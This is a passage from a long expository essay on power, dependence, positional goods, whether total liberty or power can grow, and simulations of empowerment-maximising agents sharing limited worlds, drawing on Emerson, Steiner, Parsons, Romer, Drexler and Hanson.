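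Any number of agents can share the passage in this way, but they cannot all fully control it. If both agents had a remote control, setting the door would give them at most one bit between them in any one step, as with the single lamp. The agent without a remote control is in a position like that of Cohen's prisoners, any one of whom could shut in the rest. It can reach 33 cells if we assume the other agent will leave the door open, and 16 if we don't.

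Someone who shuts the door must therefore have a further motive, such as avoiding crowding. Suppose 15 other agents wander through both rooms and no two agents can share a cell. On average about seven of them will be in the holder's room, which leaves the holder about nine cells there, including its own. If it waits until they are all in the other room and then locks the door, it has all 16 cells to itself. An agent with too few steps to leave its room gains about 0.8 bits this way. The holder may also want payment for letting others through, or influence over what they do.

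### Dependence and alternatives

How much the holder can demand depends on what the other agent can still reach when the door is locked. If there are two one-cell doors between the rooms, locking one of them cuts the other agent from 34 cells to 33, a loss of only 0.04 bits. If there is one door and the rooms have 1 cell and 31 cells, an agent in the small room loses 5.04 bits when the door is locked, and an agent in the large room loses 0.09.

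The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this kind of asymmetry. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, A's dependence on B increases with how much A wants the things B controls and decreases with how easily A can get them elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Emerson sets it equal to B's dependence on A:

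P(A over B) = D(B on A)

On this account, power belongs to a relation and not to a person, so calling somebody powerful makes no sense without saying over whom. Emerson illustrates this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally and take turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate their games. Nobody has shut B out, but B must give in more often to keep playing.

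The two-door example is consistent with Emerson's point about alternatives. But empowerment has no equivalent of his other factor, how much someone wants a thing. An agent locked out of a room it never wanted to visit loses one bit of empowerment, the same as an agent that did want to visit. Yet it doesn't depend on the keyholder in Emerson's sense, so the keyholder has no power over it.

Emerson describes four ways an unequal relation can become more balanced. The weaker party can lose interest in what the stronger one offers, find it elsewhere, give the stronger party more reason to value the relation, or join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative. These may reduce the stronger party's power equally well, but they affect the weaker party's options differently. An agent that stops caring about the far room is harder to pressure, but it still can't get in unless it finds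 a second door.

### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) apply a similar analysis to states. They argue that international networks for money and information tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to join the network that most others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off its adversaries (the "chokepoint effect") and gather information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect"). Reading the traffic doesn't stop anyone from using the network, so only the chokepoint effect takes options away directly.

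Their main financial example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they worried about depending on a rival system that First National City Bank of New York had developed. By 2016, SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Each new member made the network more useful to the others, which is the opposite of congestion. But as it grew, banks had fewer practical alternatives and losing access would do them more harm, which can increase the power of whoever controls the network.

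Farrell and Newman argue that to use a hub within its borders against others, a state also needs laws and agencies that can direct the hub's operators. The United States and its allies could monitor financial messaging and cut others off from it if they agreed. On the internet, the United States could obtain information from the companies at the hubs but had no domestic institutions for making them exclude other countries. Farrell and Newman also exempt goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network, because a buyer refused by one supplier can go to another.

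In 2026, Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz let it limit other countries' shipping while its own continued. Nearly a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran restricted passage, and within a month traffic had fallen by 90 per cent, according to AP's *Iran starts to formalize its chokehold on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Ships had to give Iran's Revolutionary Guards details of their cargo, owners and crew, and at least two paid to pass. Loadings at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal were largely unchanged, and ships connected to Iran made up about 90 per cent of the latest transits.

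Iran could already send its own ships through the strait, so closing it gave Iran money and influence but no new route. By April, Iran was demanding fees and had sharply increased its own oil sales while restricting those of its Arab neighbours, according to Semafor's *Iran maintains firm grip on Hormuz traffic* (2026). In late November, it was refusing to restore normal shipping until the United States met its demands, which included lifting a naval blockade of Iranian ports, The Jerusalem Post reported. The two-room calculation leaves out the risk that the other agent also controls a door, as the United States did with its blockade.

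Alternative routes only slightly limit what Iran can demand from ships using the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines that bypass the strait, but most of what normally passes through it has no other way out, according to the US Energy Information Administration (quoted in Mint's *Iran demands a 40-question ship declaration for Strait of Hormuz transit*). A rule against closure can also keep a passage shared. Atlantic Council's *The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz is a heavy blow* recounts that Denmark charged ships for using its straits from 1429 to 1857. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, coastal states gave up this kind of leverage because they all benefit from free passage everywhere. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the convention.

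The holder of a chokepoint can also have influence while leaving it open. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. It later suspended the ban. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China extended the suspension in November 2026 by only two months, until around the end of the two countries' trade truce. American buyers can still get the minerals under licence, but both governments are negotiating knowing that China could reimpose the ban.

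### Why ranks cannot all rise

A second door or another power station can give everyone more options, but nothing can raise everyone's rank. Ten people fill ten places, and someone who climbs from fifth to second pushes three others down one place each. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He compared competition for them to a crowd in which one person can see better by standing on tiptoe, but nobody sees better if everyone does. Hirsch's category also included things that lose value through crowding, such as quiet countryside. Unlike competition for rank, this congestion would ease if there were more countryside.

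Robert Frank, another economist, analysed the harm this competition does in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) and later work. Someone who spends money to move up a ranking moves others down, and since the spender doesn't bear that harm, people spend too much. Frank calls this a positional externality. In a 2005 paper, he asks readers to choose between a house of 4,000 square feet where others have 6,000, and one of 3,000 where others have 2,000. He says that most people choose the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks' holiday where others have six, and two weeks where others have one, most choose the four weeks. Frank infers that people care more about relative position in housing than in leisure, so competition leads them to work too much and spend too much on houses. These hypothetical choices show what people prefer rather than what they can do, since the smaller house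 has less room in it whatever the neighbours have.

Agents can waste options by competing for them. Suppose two agents compete for a room with 32 cells, and the loser gets one with 8, so the winner has 5 bits of empowerment and the loser has 3. The room goes to whoever builds the taller tower, and a coin toss settles ties. Building uses up materials worth half a bit to the builder. If neither agent builds, each can expect 4 bits. If only one builds, the builder has 4.5 bits and the other has 3. If both build, each can expect 3.5. Building gains each agent half a bit whatever the other does, so both build, and each ends up half a bit worse off than if neither had.

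The tower is pure waste because it is useless after the contest. If candidates for a surgical post compete by practising surgery, their patients benefit even though only one candidate gets the post. Competition for rank therefore wastes effort only to the extent that the effort produces nothing else of value.

### When rank changes what an agent can do

A higher rank does not in itself give an agent more reachable futures. If someone lists ten people by height and does nothing with the list, the tallest person has no more options than the shortest. (An agent that can change its own rank and see the change does gain distinguishable outcomes, like the animal that can make a flash in the dark. But it gains them from being able to move, not from being at the top.)

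Rank affects options when somebody uses it to allocate something. Suppose a college admits the top three of ten applicants. An applicant who rises from tenth to fifth still has no place, but one who rises from fourth to third gains the options that come with a place, and the applicant who was third loses them. If the college expands to ten places, the ranking is just as competitive, but it no longer affects who gets in. The rivalry over options came from the shortage of places, and the ranking only determined who missed out. Similarly, the chimpanzee in Klyubin and colleagues' list of examples gains options from its rank because rank affects its choice of mates.

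Groups can also reward members with rank. Emerson observes that a group's most valued members are often the ones who could most easily leave, so the group gives them status to make them want to stay. He adds that many people value prestige highly and that the giver loses little by granting it. The giver loses little partly because other members bear some of the loss, by ranking lower.

Ugo Pagano extended the idea of positional goods to power in *Is Power an Economic Good?* (1999). When one person consumes a private good, others get none of it, whereas people can share a public good. Pagano argues that when one person consumes a positive amount of a positional good, someone else must consume a negative amount. Power is positional in this sense because a person can give orders only if someone else is subordinate to them.

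This is true of power over others, but the total amount of such power can still change. In Emerson's terms, A's power over B always equals B's dependence on A, which is Pagano's matching. But B can have just as much power over A. Two inseparable friends have more power over each other than two casual acquaintances, so both can gain power over each other as their friendship grows. They cannot both increase what Emerson calls power advantage. A's advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A, so if A's is 3, B's is −3.

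Subordination also does not always transfer options from one agent to the other. The agent with the remote control has about one extra bit whether the door is open or shut. The agent without it is subordinate in both cases but loses its bit only when the door is shut.

### Many rankings

One objection is that people don't all compete in the same ranking. Ten people who care about ten different skills could each be the best at one of them. Frank's image of choosing the right pond illustrates a similar idea, since a swimmer who would come last in a national team may be the fastest at a local club. New rankings can be added without anyone losing, so the number of first places isn't fixed, even if each ranking is rivalrous.

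This answer is fairly convincing about self-esteem but less so about options, because the people who compete seldom choose which ranking an institution uses. Separate rankings spread options around when they control access to different things, as when an orchestra holds auditions and a hospital tests medical knowledge. They help much less when a single ranking, such as wealth, affects access to housing, schools and medical care at once.

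Emerson gives a reason to doubt that people can make a ranking matter just by caring about it. He asks whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because the pitcher contributes more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he suggests that scarcity is decisive in shaping what groups value. If so, a person who excels at something many others can do will have little to bargain with, however highly they and their friends rate it. Losing interest in a ranking, which is Emerson's first way of balancing a relation, has limits too. Like the agent that stops caring about the far room, a student who stops caring about exam marks is free of the pressure to compete but still can't get into a medical school that selects by marks.

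## Is the total of options fixed, or can it grow?

Nobody can rise in a ranking unless somebody else falls. The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that liberty works the same way, and sociologists have disputed whether political power does too. If the total of options is fixed, agents can gain options only by taking them from each other, but if it can grow, they may do better by helping to increase it.

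### Steiner's law of conservation

Steiner set out his argument in *How Free* (1983) and returned to it in a book, *An Essay on Rights* (1994). He shares with Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer what Garnett (2022) describes as a purely negative view, on which a person's freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents. The argument has four steps:

1. A freedom is a freedom to do one fully specified act, such as taking this can of beer from this refrigerator at noon today.
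2. Being free to do the act means possessing its physical components (the can, the refrigerator, some floor to stand on), or being in a position to possess them if one tried.
3. Two people cannot possess the same thing at the same time.
4. Control of a thing can therefore pass from one person to another, but the total amount of control cannot rise or fall.

*Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), a blog post on libertarian ideas of liberty, attributes the step about possession to Steiner. Steiner calls the conclusion the Law of Conservation of Liberty.

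Steiner denies that inventions such as the refrigerator make us freer than the people of classical Athens. We can open our own refrigerators, but our neighbours stop us from opening theirs, so each invention adds acts that others prevent as well as acts we can do. Steiner finds a hint of the same idea in Marx, who wrote in 1842 that freedom of the press exists even under censorship, because the censor exercises it every day.

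A 1996 review of the book, reprinted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*, explains how the law would support Steiner's theory of rights. If total liberty cannot rise, nobody can justify invading some people's liberty by claiming to increase the total, and the only question left is who should have how much.

On a street of ten people, adding a can to one person's refrigerator creates one freedom and nine unfreedoms, which don't cancel out. The total does stay constant if we measure each person's liberty as a share of everything that anyone controls, since the ten shares always add up to 100 per cent. But that total is fixed by definition, like the sum of a set of ranks, so it doesn't measure whether people can do more than before. Two agents that divide 16 cells evenly have 3 bits of empowerment each, and two that divide 32 evenly have 4 bits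 each, though each agent has half the cells in both cases.

### Replies to Steiner

The 1996 reviewer questions the assumption that only one person at a time can have a given freedom. Steiner's example is the 1990 Wimbledon championship, which Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to enter but could not both have been free to win. The reviewer asks whether each would have been free to concede a match between them. It seems so, even if they couldn't both concede, because neither would have stopped the other. This is a good point about freedom, but it does little to show that the total can grow, because each player, like each of Cohen's prisoners, has an option that they can't all take together.

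The reviewer also objects to Steiner's definition of unfreedom, which counts an act as unfree only if another person has made it impossible. Someone who accidentally locks himself in a cell is as unable to go to the theatre as someone locked in by his enemies. This objection matters more for the total, because Steiner's definition leaves out obstacles that nobody caused, while empowerment includes them. Suppose a rockfall, instead of a locked door, separates the two 16-cell rooms. Clearing it gives an agent in each room about one more bit of empowerment (assuming they can share a cell), and nobody loses anything.

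Carter (1999), in *A measure of freedom*, treats freedom as a matter of degree and measures it by the combinations of actions a person could perform together. This separates being free to act from possessing things. If Ann holds the frames for two bicycles and Ben holds the wheels, neither can cycle. If they swap one frame for two wheels, both can, even though every part still has exactly one holder, as Steiner requires. The swap also removes some options, since Ann can no longer do anything that takes two frames. But nothing guarantees that the options lost will match those gained, so the total isn't conserved.

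The abolition of slavery in the United States is a harder test. In *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, Matt Zwolinski says that if anything could make a country freer, it would be freeing about 12 per cent of its population. But slaveholders lost the freedom to do things they had done before. *Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom* denies that this was a loss of liberty, because what the slaveholders lost was "license" to aggress against others. That reply rejects the morally neutral definition of freedom on which Steiner's law depends, and it makes the total rise only by deciding beforehand which acts count.

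Empowerment is also morally neutral, so this reply doesn't work for it. But the reply isn't necessary, because undoing the conquest of the divided world of 1,024 cells would take 1 bit from the conqueror and give the captive 9.

### Can a society's power expand?

The idea that power is a fixed quantity is very old. James Read's *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (2012) cites Benedict Anderson's finding that in traditional Javanese thought the amount of power in the universe never changes, so concentrating it in one place reduces it elsewhere. In a modern version of the idea, Robert Gilpin claims that two states can both grow richer, but that one's gain in power is always the other's loss.

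The best-known dispute began when C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small, privileged class was gathering more and more of the real power in American society. Fellow sociologist Talcott Parsons replied in 1957 that Mills had considered only power over others and had overlooked what a society can do as a whole. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* defines the terms that came out of this reply. Distributive power is A's power over B, while collective power is what A and B can achieve together.

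Parsons developed the idea in 1963 by comparing power with money. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank lends that money out, creating credit that firms can use to expand the economy. Similarly, citizens trust a government by committing to obey its laws and support its policies, and the government can then do things it couldn't do before. His example was the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s.

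Power can also shrink, as credit does in a bank run. Parsons thought this had happened under McCarthyism, when accusations of disloyalty in the 1950s undermined the trust that government needs. If nobody makes new commitments, the total stays fixed, and one group's gain has to be another's loss. Parsons treats this as a special case.

Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, attacks the comparison of power with money, arguing that money is an instrument people use in their dealings, whereas power creates a relation of its own, with one party above the other. Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, finds Parsons at least as partisan as the theorists he opposed, because Parsons dismissed most of the points in dispute as unimportant.

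The most damaging criticism is probably that Parsons never explains who gets the new power. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's total output but not its household incomes. Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the first states, which emerged in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere around 3000 BC. These states created enormous collective power, but Mann speculates that most people were worse off because they could no longer leave.

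Mills and Parsons could therefore both have been right about the United States. Its government may have become able to do much more while a small group gained control over what it did. Similarly, two agents that always press their buttons together control a bit that neither can use alone. Pagano's claim that nobody can give orders without a subordinate is also about who has control, and it doesn't imply any limit on what the whole group can do.

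Read finds Mark Haugaard's work on democratic elections more promising as an account of how individuals can share in the growth. A party that loses an election keeps its ability to act and may win next time, whereas the loser of a violent struggle may stay powerless for good. Both parties therefore have a reason to preserve the rules. But this depends on the loser having a real chance of winning later, and Read doubts that everyone gains when the same side always loses.

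### Knowledge that many can use at once

The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on the difference between designs and the things that people make with them. In "Endogenous Technological Change" (1990), he treats a design as a set of instructions that any number of people can follow at once. Let *A* stand for the available designs and *X* for the rivalrous inputs, such as machines and hours of work. A second factory can use the same instructions as the first, so doubling the rivalrous inputs is enough to double output:

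*F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2*F*(*A*, *X*)

If the designs improve as well, output more than doubles:

*F*(2*A*, 2*X*) > 2*F*(*A*, *X*)

Existing designs also make it easier to find new ones. In Romer's model, a patent lets an inventor charge manufacturers for using a design, but it doesn't stop other researchers from studying the design and building on it.

If ten agents learn a technique that doubles the number of outcomes each can bring about, each gains one bit of empowerment. The ceiling on their summed empowerment may rise too, because the technique can let them reach states that nobody could reach before. Each agent still needs its own tools and materials, as Steiner could insist, but can now do more with the same ones.

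AI model weights are a current example. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable software can run the model. Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish weights for anyone to download. One person's download leaves the file intact for the next person, and the developer can't take back the copies. A company that only sells access to a model over the internet can cut off a customer.

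However, running the model takes scarce hardware. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer's graphics card has. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces this to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality, so better techniques can partly make up for a lack of hardware. But every running copy still occupies a machine, so people with more chips can do more with the same open weights.

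### Trade and joint action

Specialisation can increase options without any new knowledge. In a day, Ann can bake six loaves or make two tools, and Ben can bake two loaves or make six tools. If each works alone, Ann can end the day with any of 12 combinations of loaves and tools, counting only whole items and including days when she stops early. Ben also has 12, which makes 144 joint outcomes. If Ann only bakes and Ben only makes tools, they have up to six of each to divide between them, which makes 784 joint outcomes, or about 2.4 bits more for the pair.

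Neither Ann nor Ben can pick one of the 784 options alone, because every swap needs the other's consent. A refusal would hardly matter if there were many bakers and toolmakers to choose from, but with only one of each, specialisation creates the kind of dependence that Emerson described. If Ann forgets how to make tools, Ben can demand more bread for his.

Some outcomes are out of reach for any agent alone. Suppose two agents are on an island of 16 cells, next to another island of the same size, with a boat that takes two to row. If they can share a cell, they have 256 joint states on each island, so the boat adds one bit for the pair. An agent can reach 32 cells if its companion will row whenever asked, but only 16 if the companion refuses. As with Parsons's citizens, the extra options last only as long as the commitments behind them.

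### How shared options become rivalrous

Secrecy makes knowledge excludable but not rivalrous. There is a case for letting inventors exclude others from using their knowledge. Kitch explains in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* that without secrecy or a patent, inventors may see others take the returns on their investment, which gives them less reason to invent. But exclusion also means that fewer people use what already exists. *Arrow (1959)*, an online summary of Kenneth Arrow's paper on invention, says that the price should be zero because another user costs nothing, and that any higher price puts some users off. Patents therefore restrict the use of existing knowledge to encourage the production of new knowledge.

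Crowding makes an option rivalrous, as it did with the fast computer. A shortcut stops being quick when a thousand drivers take it, even though knowledge of the route is still just as easy to share.

Other information is valuable mainly to whoever has it first. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, assumes perfect markets and people who are uncertain about their own resources, and asks how much a community of identical people should pay for everyone to learn in advance which future will occur. His answer, quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), is "NONE." If people can't change what they produce, early news can only affect what they trade, and identical people who all hear it together have no reason to trade.

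Ann's farm produces 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and none in a dry one, and Ben's does the opposite. Before each season they agree to split the harvest, so each can count on 50 sacks. If Ann secretly learns that the year will be wet, she can refuse to split and keep all 100, so she gains 50 sacks and Ben loses 50. A public forecast before they agree is hardly better, because whoever expects a good year will refuse to share, and both lose their insurance against a bad one.

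But if the forecast comes early enough for the farmers to plant something else, the total harvest can rise, and the forecast is worth paying for even if everyone hears it. So early information is rivalrous to the extent that its holder uses it to get a larger share of a fixed total. For example, a map showing the only gold in a valley is worth much less once everyone has a copy, but a map of the valley's footpaths remains just as useful.

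### Growth against seizure

When the total can grow, an agent may gain more from its share of the growth than from taking what others have. For example, suppose two agents share a stock of 100 equally. If they leave each other alone, the stock grows to 300 and each has 150. If one of them instead seizes 90 of the original 100 and the stock never grows, it has only 90.

Eric Drexler develops this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), where advanced AI drives the growth. He measures the value of resources on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling adds the same value. If the resources are cells that an agent can reach, their value on this scale is the agent's empowerment in bits. He argues that a 50 per cent expansion would leave strong incentives for greed, whereas a thousandfold expansion would make the difference between half and nine tenths of the total seem small.

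The comparison reverses if the seizer gets the growth too. Nine tenths of 300 is 270, well above 150. The seizer comes out ahead even if just over a third of the expected growth survives, bringing the total to 167. Much therefore depends on where growth comes from. An agent that drives away the only people who know how to run a factory may end up with an idle factory, while one that seizes an oil field can probably hire others to pump the oil.

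Using a logarithmic measure doesn't by itself remove the incentive to take the larger share. Nine tenths of any total is 1.8 times as much as half of it, so an agent that takes nine tenths instead of half always gains an extra 0.85 bits. Drexler acknowledges in a note that a logarithmic model values a doubling equally at every level of wealth, but answers that people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall. An agent that maximises empowerment doesn't have this preference, because it values 0.85 bits equally at any scale.

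The risk of failure is a better reason for restraint. The table assumes that if an agent tries to seize the larger part and fails, it keeps its original half but misses the growth, and if it succeeds, it gets nine tenths of the enlarged stock. The first row uses 3.5 per cent a year, the rate Drexler gives as typical of past economic growth.

| Growth in the total stock | Gain from keeping half (bits) | Gain from taking nine tenths (bits) | Seizure pays if its chance of success is above |
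|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 per cent | 0.05 | 0.90 | 6% |
| 50 per cent | 0.58 | 1.43 | 41% |
| Threefold | 1.58 | 2.43 | 65% |
| Thousandfold | 9.97 | 10.81 | 92% |

With a thousandfold expansion at stake, an agent would need to be almost certain of winning. If it is looking only one year ahead at ordinary growth rates, a 6 per cent chance is enough. Drexler similarly says that his argument needs a single decision about a large expansion rather than a series of small ones. The agents also have to know about the expansion in advance. A conflict that could destroy what they already have would raise every figure in the last column.

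The comparison reverses more completely if agents care about rank. After peaceful growth each agent has 150, while after the seizure one has 90 and the other 10. An agent that wants only to be ahead will prefer having 90 after the seizure, however large the growth, if the growth is evenly divided. Drexler thinks that abundance would soften competition for status, since even people far down the ranking could live very well, but he concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

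The same goes for agents that fear each other, which is why Gilpin thinks states care about relative gains even when both sides are getting richer. Drexler answers that a good enough defence would let one actor hold far more than another without threatening the other. He believes such defences are feasible but says the question needs further study.

### When expansion reaches a limit

The argument also depends on continued growth. Travellers who spread out in all directions at the speed of light reach a volume of space that increases with the cube of time. After 200 years, that volume is eight times as large as after 100, but between years 1,000 and 1,100 it grows by only a third. On the assumptions in the table, the chance of success that an agent planning one century ahead would need for seizure to be worthwhile falls from 78 per cent to 33 per cent. Once growth stops, any chance is enough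 unless the agent would lose something it already has by failing.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes how competition could use up the gains even while expansion continues. In his model, colonists travel between "oases", such as stars, in ships called "seeds". A colony grows for a while, then launches seeds, many of which are lost on the way to new oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis they haven't reached, so the first to land gets it.

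The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found, if there are still plenty of free oases, is

*G* = *N* / *A*

where *N* is the number of seeds it launches and *A* is the number it has to launch for one to survive. If *G* were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could launch earlier or fly further, accept fewer survivors and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until *G* is 1. Each colony at the frontier then grows a great deal and spends the growth on speed, and on average only one of its seeds survives to found another colony.

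Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's light, so they would leave a great deal behind. But they would gain little from the resources they consumed, because they would use them to get ahead of each other, as the agents did when they built towers to compete for a room.

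Hanson describes his assumptions as common but not the only reasonable ones. He assumes that colonies are independent and varied enough for the fastest to win out, and that the process lasts many generations. He leaves property rights and coordination between colonies to later research, and either could let colonists keep more of their growth. *Space races*, a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, which allows many generations of selection. If settlers could travel directly to distant destinations, expansion would take few generations and limited resources, and selection would have far less time to favour the colonists who burn the most.

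## What happens when several artificial agents share a limited world?

Hanson's race between colonists follows from his assumptions, but simulations allow a more direct test. Researchers give artificial agents a goal and a world with limited room or resources, then see whether the agents compete. Some agents maximise their own empowerment, and others learn from rewards, such as a point for every apple they collect.

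### Crowds that seek empowerment

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, put two agents on an eight-by-eight grid where an agent that left on one side came back on the other. The agents had L-shaped bodies of various sizes, and any move that would have made them overlap failed. Each agent sensed its own position and up to six bits of information about the other's. As long as the agents could sense each other, larger bodies gave them more empowerment, up to a point, even though the agents could block each other's moves.

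This result arises partly because the calculation leaves out the agent's knowledge of where it started, so it measures what Capdepuy and colleagues call "blind" empowerment. On a wrapped grid, an agent that could have started anywhere is equally likely to end up on any tile, whichever way it moved, so its position alone gives no information about its action. A neighbour that it can bump into serves as a landmark. If the agent ends up directly to the left of its neighbour, it is more likely to have moved right than left. An agent that remembered its starting tile wouldn't need the neighbour. The gains were also tiny, with empowerment below 0.02 bits in every condition.

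Capdepuy and colleagues put different numbers of agents, each one tile in size, on a grid and had them move at random. The agents could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction. Their empowerment was highest at intermediate densities and lowest when the grid was nearly empty or nearly full, because an agent with nobody nearby gets the same reading wherever it goes, and an agent in a packed crowd can't move. Additional agents therefore increase an agent's options up to a certain density and reduce them beyond it. For agents that adjusted their actions to their current reading, the density that gave the highest empowerment also depended on the range of their sensors.

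In the last experiment, 1,000 agents on a wrapped 100-by-100 grid tried to increase their own empowerment. Each could sense the number of agents in the seven-by-seven square around it. After every million moves, the program recalculated which readings were associated with the most empowerment, and the agents then moved towards those readings. They formed dense clusters with rings of other agents around them, blocks with regular holes, and groups that pulsed between high and low density. Empowerment sometimes rose sharply as a structure formed, but no structure lasted. Because empowerment also stayed below 0.01 bits, the experiment provides stronger evidence that selfish agents can produce order than that they gain much from it.

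Salge and colleagues later summarised this work together with Capdepuy's thesis and concluded that the outcome depends heavily on the scenario. In some scenarios, one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, as in a zero-sum game. In others, selfish agents all end up with high empowerment, and in still others they settle into more complex equilibria. Nobody had yet worked out a formal way to classify these scenarios.

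### Other agents as noise

Counting outcomes works on a small grid but not in a continuous world, where positions and forces can take any value. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) avoids counting by treating the agents as users of an interference channel. Each agent has a separate receiver, which is its own future state, and the other agents' actions reach that receiver as noise. In the model behind the capacity region, by contrast, all the agents' signals go to one receiver.

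The method has four steps:

1. The program predicts what would happen if nobody acted, then works out how a small push by each agent would change every agent's later state.
2. Each agent has a limited amount of effort. Taking the others' behaviour as given, it puts the effort into the pushes whose effects stand out best from the noise. Engineers call this water-filling.
3. This changes the noise that the other agents face, so they redo their own calculations. The rounds continue until nobody changes anything, which is a Nash equilibrium.
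4. Each agent takes the action that most increases its empowerment, and the program starts again from the new state.

If an agent senses a single quantity, such as its own angle, its empowerment in bits is

*E* = ½ log₂(1 + *S* / (*N* + *J*))

where *S* is the strength of the agent's own effect on that quantity, *N* is the noise in its sensor and *J* is the interference from everyone else. An agent with *S* = 15 and *N* = 1 has 2 bits if it is alone. If another agent's actions add 4 units of interference, it has 1 bit. The lost bit doesn't go to the other agent, whose empowerment depends on its own receiver. Interference of this kind is a side effect, like one factory's smoke drifting over another.

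The equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Suppose two agents each have *S* = 15 and *N* = 1, and their actions affect each other as strongly as they affect themselves, so *J* is 15 for both. Each then has about 0.48 bits of empowerment. Neither can gain by easing off alone, because that would only weaken its own signal. If they took turns, each would have 2 bits half the time, for an average of 1. The same problem arose with the single lamp, and Shah and colleagues' agents cannot arrange turns because they neither communicate nor coordinate.

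The method also has to assume how the other agents behave. It assumes that they are making the best use of their own channels when it measures an agent's empowerment, but that they will do nothing during the next step when it chooses the agent's action. An agent may therefore make a move that would have helped only if its neighbours had done nothing.

### Two linked pendulums

Shah and colleagues first applied the method to two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent turns the hinge of its own pendulum and senses only that pendulum's angle. The upright position is attractive to the agents because it is unstable. An upright pendulum falls further in the direction of a small push, whereas a hanging one swings back, so a little effort can greatly change the upright pendulum's later angle.

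The researchers varied the torque, or turning force, available to each agent. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright, stayed there and held the weaker one back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, they could get upright together. Each then had high empowerment, though generally less than an agent that dominated a much weaker partner. With less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither of two selfish agents got upright.

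The upright position is therefore only partly rivalrous. Unlike Capdepuy's bathroom, it can be occupied by both agents at once, but each usually has less control there than a dominant agent would. This comparison covers only the dominant agent's control, so it doesn't show that domination gives the pair more control in total.

The researchers then had the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, while the left-hand agent remained selfish. The left-hand agent now got upright over a much wider range of torques than it had beside a selfish partner. It also needed less torque of its own as its helper became stronger. A partner's strength can therefore increase or reduce an agent's options, depending on the partner's goal. Because the researchers varied both strength and goals in the same world, this is unusually clear evidence that the physical connection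 between two agents does not by itself determine who gains.

### Why one flock aligns and another splits

The other test used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed on a plane with wrapped edges. In the standard version of this model, which the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced in 1995, each agent's heading drifts towards those of its neighbours, and the flock soon moves in one direction. Shah and colleagues also let each agent steer and gave it a sensor that registered only its own heading.

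Without steering, average empowerment fell steadily as the flock lined up, because each agent had less and less influence over its own direction. When the agents steered to maximise their own empowerment, they kept substantially more of it. Starting from random headings, they formed thin strands and then a single band that wrapped around the world, with two streams moving in opposite directions. The usual measure of order, which is 1 when all agents head the same way and 0 when their headings cancel out, stayed near 0 throughout.

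The agents interfere with each other mainly at close range. Shah and colleagues grouped pairs of agents by distance and measured how much one agent's steering affected the other. The average effect was about 730 times as strong in the nearest group as in the next. In a large enough space, most agents would hardly affect each other.

In a variant with 100 agents, all but one tried to maximise the empowerment of a single "leader". The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock, which took a common heading. The others gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. Nobody forced them to, but the result resembles domination in that one agent has more control and the rest have less.

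An earlier experiment with a similar goal produced nearly the opposite of the two streams. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) gave each agent a ring of 40 visual sensors, each of which registered whether other agents filled most of its section of the view. At every step, an agent could go straight at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. For each of these five moves, it looked four steps ahead, assumed that the others would keep moving in a straight line, and counted the different views it could have. It then chose the move with the highest count.

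This is close to maximising empowerment. The main difference is that the agents counted views along the way as well as at the end. Fifty of them formed a tight flock with an order of about 0.98, although their goal did not include staying together or facing the same way. They also collided 100 to 1,000 times less often than agents in a control simulation, because each agent counted no views beyond a predicted collision.

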